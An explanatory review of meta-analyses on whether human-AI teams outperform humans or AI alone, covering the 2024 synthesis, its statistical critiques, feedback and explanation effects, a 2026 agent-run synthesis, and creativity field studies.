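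That argument holds for the negative average, but the 0.64 is less certain. The team did not correct it because, in their view, many correction methods overcorrect. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which helps with quality but leaves out unpublished experiments, where failures are most likely to be found. The true average gain over unaided people is probably smaller than 0.64, though the bias would have to be very large to account for all of it.

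### Which partner was better alone

Of the factors examined, synergy was most strongly associated with which partner scored better alone. It averaged 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) when the human scored better and −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) when the AI did.

The overall loss depends heavily on how often experimenters happened to pick an AI that outperformed their participants. The AI was ahead in 249 of the 370 comparisons, or 67%. The effect was −0.54 in those comparisons and 0.46 where humans were ahead, and weighting the two by their share of comparisons gives −0.21, close to the pooled −0.23. An even split would have given about −0.04.

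The researchers also give a second figure for the experiments where the human was better, 0.39 instead of 0.46. Both describe the same 121 effects, but the 0.46 comes from a regression on all 370 effects and the 0.39 from a separate model of the 121 alone, which a referee had requested. When the human is the better partner, "better than the best" and "better than the human" are the same comparison, so synergy and augmentation ought to be equal. The regressions on all 370 effects put them at 0.46 and 0.40. Each regression estimates one amount of scatter for the whole collection, and the scatter is about three times as large for synergy as for augmentation. More scatter makes the weights more equal, which gives small experiments more influence and shifts the average. The separate models estimate scatter only from experiments where the human was better, and both figures are 0.39. The 0.39 is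 more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on experiments where the AI was better. For those experiments, the two methods give nearly the same synergy, −0.53 in the separate model and −0.54 in the regression.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That judgment matters because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

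Part of the pattern needs no such explanation, because it follows from the human having the final say. If participants ignored the AI completely, the combination would score the same as the human alone. Synergy would then be zero where the human is better and negative where the AI is better, by exactly the AI's lead. Participants who partly ignore the AI would land somewhere in between. So people who keep too many of their own answers would produce losses in the experiments where the AI was ahead, however good or bad they were at spotting its mistakes.

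When people outperform the AI, ignoring it yields no gain, so to gain 0.39 these participants must have accepted the AI's right answers more often than they fell for its wrong ones. The hypothesis about judgement could help explain this and is plausible, but the synthesis cannot test it because the researchers collected average scores for each condition and did not record when people followed the AI.

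The same feature has the opposite effect on augmentation. People gained 0.74 over working alone when the AI was the better partner and 0.40 when the human was. The experiments where AI helped people most were also the ones where the team fell furthest short of the AI alone, so an organisation that measured only the gain to its staff would see the largest gains where the staff reduced accuracy the most.

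### Decision tasks and creation tasks

On decision tasks, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or AI alone, with an average effect of −0.27 (interval −0.44 to −0.10) across 336 effect sizes. On creation tasks, they did better by 0.19 on average across 34 effect sizes, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. MIT Sloan gives classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts, answering questions in a chat and generating images as examples of creation tasks.

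The gain on creation tasks is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.006). That difference is 0.46, with a standard error of about 0.16 calculated from the two separate estimates, which gives an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that combinations did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but not that they produced a gain on creation tasks. The press release went further, describing combinations on creative tasks as often better than the best of humans or AI alone. With 34 effects, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that the losses typical of decision tasks did not show up in creation tasks.

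The researchers' explanation is again a hypothesis. A creation task often combines a part that calls for insight with a lot of routine production, which the AI can take over. An illustrator needs an idea for a picture and then has to fill in the details, and someone writing a report needs to know the subject and also has to produce boilerplate. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the entire decision, and the person then has to choose between two complete answers. Michelle Vaccaro, the study's first author, told MIT Sloan that generative AI also allows a cycle of drafting and editing that earlier systems did not.

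Results on decision tasks varied with the type of answer required. On yes-or-no questions, synergy averaged −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31). This was one of the two worst groups, and it would include an office where staff approve or reject a yes-or-no recommendation. On questions with several categories, such as naming the species in a photograph, synergy averaged 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39), about the same as on creation tasks. The 24 effects from numerical answers averaged −0.81. Averaging two numerical estimates helps little when one is much worse than the other, although it can otherwise beat both partners. In these experiments the AI seems to have been the better partner almost every time, as the loss against the AI alone (−0.77) was nearly the same as the loss against the better of the two.

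### Data, type of AI and year

Synergy also varied with the kind of data people worked on, the type of AI, and the year of publication. The table lists these three features, with task type for comparison. "Simpler models" are machine-learning methods that do not use deep neural networks. "Simulated" means that the experimenters scripted the AI's answers in advance or supplied them by hand.

| Group | Number of effects | Against the better partner (95% interval) | Against the AI alone |
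|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** decision | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.22 |
| creation | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 1.07 |
| **Data:** numbers | 24 | −1.08 (−1.28 to −0.89) | −1.05 |
| several types | 78 | −0.55 (−0.85 to −0.25) | −0.34 |
| text | 96 | −0.17 (−0.47 to 0.13) | 0.63 |
| video | 8 | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.32) | 0.46 |
| images | 164 | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) | 0.69 |
| **AI:** simpler models | 107 | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) | −0.32 |
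| simulated | 65 | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) | 0.55 |
| deep learning | 198 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) | 0.61 |
| **Year:** 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | −0.21 |
| 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 130 | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.82 |
| 2023 (to June) | 65 | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.67 |

Vaccaro and colleagues call the apparent improvement from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023 "suggestive". They tentatively attribute it to experimenters paying more attention to designs that might elicit synergy, and note that it was slow compared with the progress of AI systems over the same years.

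The last column suggests another reading, that the groups with better synergy are mostly those where humans had the larger lead over the AI, which the team had already found to be the strongest moderator. The better partner and the AI alone are different baselines only where the human is ahead, so the gap between the last two columns roughly shows how often, and by how much, people were better than the AI in each group. The gap is almost nil for numerical data, 0.49 for decision tasks and 0.88 for creation tasks. By year, it was about 0.35 in 2020 and 2021, 0.81 in 2022 and 0.56 in 2023. Text is an exception, with a small loss despite a large gap.

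The improvement over the years might mean that people and AI learned to work together better, or that later experimenters chose tasks where people had the advantage. Augmentation hardly changed from 2020 to 2022 (0.64, 0.60 and 0.58) before rising to 0.81 in 2023, which for most of the period fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The team could not tell the two explanations apart because they ran a separate regression for each feature. They suspected that the features interact, but had too few studies to check.

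Running many regressions also makes chance findings more likely. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered eight of these moderators, and a strict correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. Data type easily meets that threshold, as does which partner was better, though the latter was not one of the eight. Task type is right at the threshold, while year (p = 0.015) and type of AI (p = 0.026) do not meet it.

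Whether the same people worked both with and without the AI also mattered, but only for augmentation. The gain averaged 0.74 when the same people did both and 0.52 when different people did each. People who work alone first may have had more practice by the time they use the AI, though the synthesis does not establish that this is the reason.

### Explanations, confidence and expertise

Researchers who build decision aids have focused much of their effort on what the AI shows alongside its answer, such as its reasons or its confidence. The team found no significant difference in synergy from either. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It averaged −0.12 when participants saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not, a difference that favors showing confidence but could easily be due to chance.

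Expertise made no significant difference either. The average effect was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although the interval for experts was wider (−0.51 to 0.04). Paid online workers did somewhat worse than other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but that difference was not significant either. The finding on expertise does not contradict the result about which partner was better alone, because an expert can still be worse than the AI at the task.

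Based on these results, Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less emphasis on explanations, displayed confidence and type of participant. This advice goes further than the evidence supports. An average difference near zero could mean that explanations never mattered, or that they helped in some experiments and misled people in others. A later re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, points towards the second possibility. In it, explanations were associated with gains when participants also received outcome feedback, and with losses when they did not.

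The researchers include the division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of the work by prior arrangement, among the "significant and less researched" features they recommend studying instead. But it was not a significant moderator. Only 3 of the 106 experiments used it, and their 4 effects averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, while the other 366 averaged −0.24. That interval is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate loss. The case for dividing the work rests mainly on the theoretical argument that each partner should do what it does better, which few experiments had tested by June 2023.

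## Criticisms and re-analysis of the 2024 result

Researchers who have responded to the 2024 synthesis mostly accept its numbers but dispute what they mean. Its average effect is the easiest finding to criticize because the individual effects vary so much.

### What the average predicts for a new case

The 95% prediction interval of −2.4 to 1.9 for a new setting follows from three figures that Vaccaro and colleagues published: the average synergy (−0.23), the variance of the true effects (1.19) and the standard error of the average (about 0.08). The calculation combines the two kinds of uncertainty and multiplies by 1.99, the usual factor for a 95% range with about 92 degrees of freedom:

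−0.23 ± 1.99 × √(1.19 + 0.08²) = −0.23 ± 2.17.

This interval is calculated from their figures; they did not report it. The standard error adds almost nothing to its width, so another hundred similar experiments would estimate the average more precisely but barely narrow the interval. If the true effects are normally distributed, about 42% of them are above zero.

The share is similar in the raw results, where the combination beat the better partner in 140 of 315 accuracy comparisons in decision tasks (44%). The two shares are less comparable than they look, because the 315 measured effects include sampling noise and leave out creation tasks. Both shares also count tiny gains as successes. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 35% of settings would show synergy of at least 0.2, the conventional size of a small effect, and about 51% would show a loss of at least 0.2.

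Vaccaro and colleagues do not state whether the variance of 1.19 includes differences within experiments as well as between them. It probably does, because only then do their four analyses imply about the same sampling error, as they should, since all four use the same participants. If 1.19 covered only differences between experiments, the interval would widen to about −2.7 to 2.3, but the share of settings with synergy would stay near 43%.

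A manager who knows whether the human or the AI performs better alone can get a better estimate than the overall average, because the same calculation gives quite different odds for each of the two groups of experiments.

| Better partner alone | Average synergy | Variance of true effects | 95% prediction interval | Share of settings with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either (all 370 effects) | −0.23 | 1.19 | −2.4 to 1.9 | 42% |
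| AI (249) | −0.53 | 1.25 | −2.8 to 1.7 | 32% |
| Human (121) | 0.39 | 0.49 | −1.0 to 1.8 | 71% |

Although the results vary widely, an organisation that already has a strong AI has only about a one in three chance of synergy. Without other information about the case, someone who assumes that a human-AI pair will beat both its members is still more likely to be wrong than right.

### Taking the higher of two noisy scores

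Vaccaro and colleagues measured synergy by comparing the human-AI combination with whichever partner scored higher alone. They had to rely on each experiment's measured scores, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate that partner's true performance.

Suppose that in a second benefits office the caseworkers alone, the software alone and the two together each get 75% of claims right in the long run. A small trial measures each solo score as either 72% or 78%, with equal probability, which gives four equally likely results. In one of them both solo scores are 72%, and in the other three at least one is 78%. The baseline, which is the higher solo score, therefore averages 76.5%. The combination's measured score averages 75%, so the trial will on average show a loss of 1.5 points where none exists. With a standard deviation of 12 points, that is an eighth of a standard deviation.

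The bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the partners' true scores grows. In the first invented office, with true scores of 70 and 79, errors of 3 points could never put the caseworkers ahead (73 against 76 at the closest). The baseline would then average 79, the correct value.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much this bias contributes to the 2024 result, but its maximum can be roughly estimated. The variance of the true effects and the I² of 97.7% imply that the typical effect size has a sampling variance of about 0.028. In an experiment with that sampling variance and separate, equally large groups, the bias would be about 0.07 if the human and the AI were equally good, and smaller otherwise. The bias would be larger in smaller experiments. Even if the human and the AI were equally good in every experiment, a bias of 0.07 would account for less than a third of the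 average loss.

The choice of test cases adds further noise, though some of it cancels out. An AI that happens to do well on the chosen cases also gives better advice on them, which raises both the baseline and the combination's score.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, computed from the errors measured on a particular dataset. On that definition there is no bias to correct, because the claim concerns only those cases and measurements. Bias becomes a concern when someone generalises the result to new cases. A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how big the gain was or how much of people's time it took.

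An experimenter with the raw data can test for synergy while allowing for noise among participants. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a stock-management experiment in which people working with a large language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the two baselines (0.484). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their participants and recalculating the gap, and got a p-value of 0.0001. Taking the higher score makes the baseline harder to beat, which biases the comparison against a positive result like this one. But people in the "human-only" condition already had advice from a conventional stock-planning algorithm, so the experiment tests what the language model adds to that algorithm.

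### An AI whose score never varies

Hedges' g needs a standard deviation for each condition, and it is not obvious how to define one for an AI working alone. In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues define it for all three conditions as the spread of scores across participants. If every participant judges the same 30 images and the AI gives the same answers each time, the AI's standard deviation is zero. If each participant gets a different random set of images, the AI's score varies with the set, and the same system could have a standard deviation of several points.

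The supplement gives no rule for which standard deviation to use when an AI gives everyone the same answers, and the choice changes the effect size. With a standard deviation of 12, the first invented office's 3-point loss to its software is an effect of −0.25. The ordinary formula for equally large groups pools that 12 with a zero for the software, which gives a standard deviation of 8.5 and an effect of −0.35. The loss looks 41% bigger, although the accuracy figures are the same.

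This problem affects only comparisons with the AI, so it would exaggerate losses where the AI is ahead without changing the gains where humans are ahead. In the worst case, where every AI had a standard deviation of zero and Vaccaro and colleagues pooled it in this way, correcting the AI-ahead average from −0.53 to about −0.37 would roughly halve the overall loss. There is no evidence that this happened throughout the collection, and some experiments surely did give the AI a nonzero standard deviation. Changing the standard deviation also cannot reverse the direction of any comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could rerun the analysis using only the standard deviation of the human scores.

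### Short sessions and one way of working together

For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reread all 74 papers and recorded features of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had not coded. Two coders reviewed each study independently, and Berger settled disagreements.

| Feature | Number of the 370 effect sizes |
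|---|---|
| Laboratory or online setting, one task at a time | 370 |
| A single session | 332 |
| No practice trials | 215 |
| The AI gave one specific answer | 283 |
| The AI gave several possible answers | 85 |
| The AI's answer took effect unless the person vetoed it | 2 |
| The person saw the AI's answer while deciding | 236 |
| The person decided first and could then revise | 114 |
| Advice on request, after a delay, or when the AI judged it necessary | 20 |
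| Payment for good performance | 141 |
| No such payment, or none reported | 229 |

Participants judged a median of 30 cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues counted 164 of the effect sizes as coming from paid online workers. So in the usual experiment, someone used an unfamiliar system for about half an hour, saw its answers and made the final decisions.

 (The half hour is a guess from the number of cases.)

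In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that synergy is scarce partly because most systems leave people to validate, override or defer to a recommendation, while designers concentrate on explanations, trust and interfaces. They list other choices that designers could vary. For example, an AI could coach the person or challenge their assumptions instead of proposing an answer, or it could raise concerns unprompted at some moments and wait for questions at others. The list, which came from workshops and a reading of the literature, is good evidence that many arrangements remain untried, but not that they would work better.

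The experiments may also overstate how well humans and AI perform together. Real reviewers handle several tasks at once, and Turchi and colleagues themselves note that people can lose expertise if they rely too much on automation, a loss that a single session would not reveal. Replacing the online workers with other participants might not improve results much, since the online workers did only slightly worse and the difference could be due to chance.

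In the peer-review reports published by Nature Human Behaviour, one referee raised a different kind of selection. The referee wrote that experimenters tend to study tasks that AI does well, so the combination will rarely perform best as the technology improves. The researchers agreed that AI may outperform people on a growing number of tasks, but replied that this would not end collaboration. The objection is a serious one for the average of −0.23, which depends heavily on how often the AI outperformed people. It is less relevant to an office considering whether to automate a task because the software does it well.

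The narrow sample is partly an advantage for evaluating human checkpoints, because most of the experiments resemble one. But they don't reproduce a reviewer's job, which involves thousands of similar cases, other duties and a stake in the outcome.

### Feedback and the chance to learn

Berger and colleagues mainly object that most participants in these experiments had no way to find out when the AI was wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Participants learned the correct answer after every case in 94 of those, and after every 30 cases in the other 4. No experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, and only three of the ten papers tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

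Explanations and feedback could work together. Suppose the software in the benefits office marks a claim as ineligible and shows the reason, a missing payslip. A caseworker who later learns the correct answers may notice, after a few dozen claims, that the software is usually wrong about self-employed people, who have no payslips. She can then use the explanations to identify which claims to watch and the feedback to decide what to do about them. Without feedback, she sees only a reason that sounds sensible, and may trust the software more without knowing whether she should.

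Berger and colleagues tested the idea with Bayesian meta-regressions on the existing data. They fitted many models, with and without a feedback effect and with and without an allowance for publication bias, then averaged them, giving more weight to models that better accounted for the data. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the models' assumptions.

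| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all experiments, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Among experiments with explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and the data were about 21 times as probable under models with a feedback effect as under models without one. Among experiments without explanations, the data slightly favoured no effect of feedback.

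The loss for explanations without feedback is the most certain estimate in the table. The estimate of 0.30 for explanations with feedback is much less certain because its interval includes zero, so the abstract's phrase "associated with positive synergy" is generous. Of the ten papers with feedback, the supplement lists only four that also gave explanations. One of the four covers three tasks (judging beer reviews, judging Amazon reviews and answering questions from the US law-school admission test) and supplies more effect sizes than any other paper on the list.

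The counts also need checking. The paper-by-paper figures in Berger and colleagues' supplement add up to 68 effect sizes with feedback, 30 fewer than the 98 they analysed. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues, whose coding they say they used, report 142. These may be reporting errors that don't affect the results, but an estimate based on 24 effect sizes could change if a few of them were moved to another group.

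Berger and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. Experimenters who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, or AI systems closer to their participants' level. The team added each of Vaccaro and colleagues' moderators to the model alongside feedback, and the direction of the effect held in all 12 versions. This helps, but each version tests only one rival explanation, and none can account for features that nobody coded.

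The referee file contains a small hint in the same direction. When a referee doubted that combinations could beat a dominant partner, Vaccaro and colleagues named five papers that had found synergy, and four of them are among the ten with feedback. If feedback were unrelated to synergy, one would expect fewer than one of the five to be in that group. This hint comes from the same data, though, so it isn't independent evidence.

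Averages over a whole session may hide some of the learning that happens during it. Berger and colleagues therefore looked at three datasets with results for each case. They found that participants followed a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. If people learn this way, scores from later cases would show more synergy than session averages do.

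Workplaces often lack the conditions for this kind of learning. Berger and colleagues point out that learning suffers when feedback is noisy or delayed. A benefits office may never find out that it wrongly refused someone who did not appeal. An office that shows its reviewers explanations but cannot tell them the outcomes is closest to the third row of the table, where the average effect was −0.31, a little worse than the original average of −0.23.

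### What participants were told

Even a perfectly rational participant might have been unable to do well in many of these experiments. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can claim people decided badly only if the participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the options, the possible true answers and how they will be scored. They must also be able to judge how likely each answer is once they have seen the AI's advice.

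People need more than an AI's accuracy to decide whether to accept its verdict. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 80% of eligible claims and 80% of ineligible ones. In an office where half of all claims are ineligible, it marks 50 in 100 as ineligible and is right about 40 of them, or 80%. In an office where only 10 in 100 are ineligible, it marks 26 as ineligible and is right about 8 of them, or 31%. Someone with no other evidence should accept an "ineligible" verdict in the first office and overrule it in the second. A participant who knows only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell which office they are in, and if they follow the AI in the second, an experimenter may record overreliance.

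Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. It was relevant to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, 7 in every condition and 3 in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one that determined their pay.

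When an experiment meets the standard, a researcher can look for where people lost performance. They may have started with a wrong idea of how common each answer is, misread the display, drawn the wrong inference from it, or chosen the wrong action given what they believed. If the experiment doesn't meet the standard, a shortfall could also come from participants guessing differently about what the experimenter wanted.

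The 26% applies to the 46 studies and is not an estimate for the 2024 synthesis, which used a different sample. Berger and colleagues do note that some of the criticised studies are in both. The critique also doesn't invalidate the synthesis's averages, because Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that access to an AI raised or lowered accuracy, even if participants were poorly informed. But if they were poorly informed, the experiment can't show that they used the AI badly. The critique therefore weakens the evidence for the loss less than it weakens the explanations for it, including the hypothesis that people who are worse than the AI are also worse at judging when to trust it.

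One could argue that a vague experiment is more realistic because real caseworkers don't know the exact odds either. Hullman and colleagues reply that people at work have their own goals and prior beliefs, and that leaving information out of an experiment does not reproduce these. Berger and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to think the literature is too pessimistic about people, which goes further than the argument supports. If participants had too little information, their results are hard to interpret, and better-informed participants might have done better or about the same.

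A related proposal is to examine what information each partner has that the other has not used. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes this approach, which separates two kinds of failure. People may know nothing that the AI has missed, in which case no training or redesign could produce synergy, or they may recognise a tenth of the AI's errors and still fail to act on what they know. An experiment with either failure could have an effect size of −0.2, so the two cannot be distinguished using the average scores that Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

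## The 2026 synthesis of experiments with generative AI

Most experiments in the 2024 synthesis tested AI systems that label images or score cases, and its search ended in June 2023, when few experiments with chatbots had been published. Vaccaro and colleagues built *AutoAnalysis* to find out whether its conclusions also apply to systems that write, draw and program. The analysis reruns on a schedule to include new papers. The published results come from the run of 26 October 2026, and the figures on the project's website will diverge from them as later runs add papers.

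### A review done by AI agents

In this synthesis, AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, do the work that research assistants would normally do. In June 2026 the team searched two databases for abstracts that mentioned people, generative AI, collaboration and an experiment. They added the studies covered by twelve earlier reviews in fields such as education, programming and medicine, for a total of 1,759 records. An agent then looks up every paper that cites a qualifying paper or is cited by one, and repeats the search from each newly accepted paper.

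This search produced 15,495 records. A screening agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read their titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A reviewing agent then looked for the full texts and kept 420 papers, and an extracting agent recorded averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants from them. The reviewing and extracting agents both ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The team preregistered its inclusion rules, which differ from those of the 2024 synthesis in two main ways. The AI had to be generative, and a paper no longer had to report how the AI performed alone. The second change adds many experiments on augmentation but none on synergy. Only 54 of the 451 experiments that measured augmentation also scored the AI alone, so the newer synthesis has about half as many experiments on synergy as the older one (106).

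Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 54 experiments may differ systematically from the rest. Plausibly, researchers score the AI alone mainly on tasks it can finish unaided, where it is more likely to outperform the human. If so, the average synergy in the 54 would be lower than the average across all 451 experiments.

### What the checks can and cannot detect

The team checked 30 papers by hand at each of three stages (screening, reviewing and extraction), which they call a sanity check, but they report no error rates for it. They also built an auditing agent on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, Anthropic, and had it redo 30 decisions at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the reviewing decisions. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers.

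These samples are small. Agreement on 27 of 30 papers is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 97%. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten, or about 40 of the 420. The 83% is also hard to interpret, because every disagreement at that stage arose when the auditing agent could not open the full text.

Two models can agree and both be wrong. For example, some papers report a standard error where a reader expects a standard deviation. With 25 people in a group, the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation, so a model that confused the two would turn an effect of 0.2 into 1.0. If both models made this mistake, the audit would record agreement.

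The audits are weakest at finding eligible papers among the 13,092 records that the screening agent rejected. If just 1% of those records were eligible, the synthesis would be missing about 130 papers, nearly a third as many as it includes, and a random sample of 30 rejected records would probably contain none of them. The audit results also cover only the extracted numbers, not the agent's coding of features such as the type of task or how people and AI shared the work. The moderator results depend on that coding.

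### The same pattern, from fewer experiments on synergy

| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments that scored the AI alone | 106 | 54 |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Synergy without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |

People with generative AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the difference of 0.12 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The apparent increase also depends on a few experiments. The researchers flagged 8 of the 54 as outliers, and without them the average was −0.20 (p = 0.004), slightly closer to zero than the corresponding 2024 figure. The evidence for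 a loss is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence that generative AI has made it bigger is very weak.

As in 2024, the estimated gain over unaided people is probably too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing from a lopsided funnel plot, added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not rule out bias. For synergy, the link between smaller experiments and larger effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

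The two syntheses share almost no papers, which makes the repeated pattern more convincing. But they share a team, a definition of synergy and a statistical method, so any bias from taking the higher of two noisy solo scores, or from an AI whose score never varies, could affect both.

In the 2024 synthesis, synergy appeared to rise with year of publication, reaching 0.11 in 2023. The rise did not carry over to the newer experiments, which average −0.35 in the 2026 synthesis. The 2026 paper does not discuss a trend by year, but its average fits the view that the earlier rise came from the tasks experimenters happened to choose.

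It is less clear whether human-AI combinations still achieve more synergy on creation tasks than on decision tasks, as they did in the 2024 analysis. *AutoAnalysis* shows that AI alone outperformed people by a wider margin on decision tasks than on creation tasks (p < 0.001), and that the two scored about the same on creation tasks. But Vaccaro and colleagues do not say whether synergy still differs between the two kinds of task, and the only feature they link to higher synergy is division of labour. Other writers treat the 2024 finding as settled. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), for example, reports that creation tasks "demonstrated performance gains", although the 2024 interval for those tasks included zero.

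### Division of labour and explanations

Human-AI combinations had higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 only three experiments had used such an arrangement, too few to detect an effect. The new result is consistent with each partner taking the work it does better.

This is still weak evidence, because the moderator analyses are exploratory and the team did not correct for the number of tests. A strict correction for just two tests would require a p-value below 0.025, which the synergy result does not meet. The team kept any category with at least three effect sizes from two experiments, so the category could be very small. Experimenters who divide the work may also choose tasks that are easy to divide.

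Explanations were associated with higher augmentation (p = 0.002), a result that would survive a strict correction for up to 25 tests. This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 synthesis, whose message Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summed up as "Explanations Didn't Help". The 2024 result concerned synergy, whereas augmentation is the gain over unaided people. If explanations make people follow the AI more often, their scores will rise wherever the AI performs better than they do, even if they follow its mistakes too. That would increase augmentation without bringing the team closer to synergy. The 2026 synthesis did not track when people followed the AI, so this is only a possible interpretation.

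As in the 2024 synthesis, people gained most when the AI was the stronger partner (p = 0.007). Human-AI combinations beat unaided people by a wide margin in those experiments, but not in experiments where people were stronger. When the person is stronger, synergy and augmentation both compare the combination with the person alone. The 2024 synthesis found average synergy of 0.46 in such cases, but the newer experiments seem to show a smaller gain, or none.

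### Creative work and the sameness of ideas

Many people expect human-AI pairs to do well at creative tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The search for studies ended in May 2025. The tasks included writing stories, inventing products and thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. GPT-4 was the most common model, followed by GPT-3.5.

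| Comparison | Hedges' g (95% interval) | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against human alone, on creativity | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) | 100 |
| Human with AI against human alone, on creativity | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) | 21 |
| Human with AI against human alone, on diversity of ideas | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) | 6 |

Many of the studies scored AI alone, but Holzner and colleagues did not pool the comparison between people with AI and AI alone, which is needed to test for synergy. They cite a study that found no significant gain from adding human input to ideas ChatGPT had generated.

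The first row looks like a tie between people and AI, but one study supplies 52 of its 100 effect sizes. Holzner and colleagues tested the result by removing one effect at a time, which cannot show how much it depends on that study. Their funnel plot was also lopsided, and a trim-and-fill correction added 24 hypothetical studies and moved the average to 0.36 in favour of AI. They write elsewhere that their tests raised no substantial concern about bias, which is hard to reconcile with a correction that changes which side is ahead. A safer conclusion is that the average depends heavily on the task. People were ahead on creative writing (−0.72), and AI was ahead on finding unusual uses for objects (0.86).

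The gain of 0.27 for people with AI is small, and removing a single effect can be enough to make its interval include zero.

The last row measures diversity rather than quality. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) defines the diversity of a collection by how many kinds of thing it contains, how evenly they occur and how much they differ. Its main example is an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which plot ideas from an AI made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike. Across the four studies that Holzner and colleagues could pool, the loss of diversity was large. Removing one extreme result reduced the estimated loss to −0.66.

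Scoring each idea separately cannot reveal this loss. Suppose a company asks fifty employees for one idea each and intends to develop the best two. With AI, the average idea may improve, but if thirty of the ideas are versions of the same suggestion, the company has fewer options to choose from. As its title indicates, the *Diverse AI Personas* paper proposes having the AI adopt several different personas as a remedy.

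### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Two field experiments come closer to ordinary work than most laboratory studies, though neither measured how well AI did alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a one-day workshop with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants came up with five ideas for meeting a real need of their business unit, then chose one and developed it. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the solutions.

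Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding AI to a pair did not significantly change its score (p = 0.24), and one person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

These gains are relative to people working alone. The experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show how much the professionals added. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solutions, which were also more than twice the usual length. The AI's first answer to the business problem, submitted unedited, might have scored well below these solutions or just as high.

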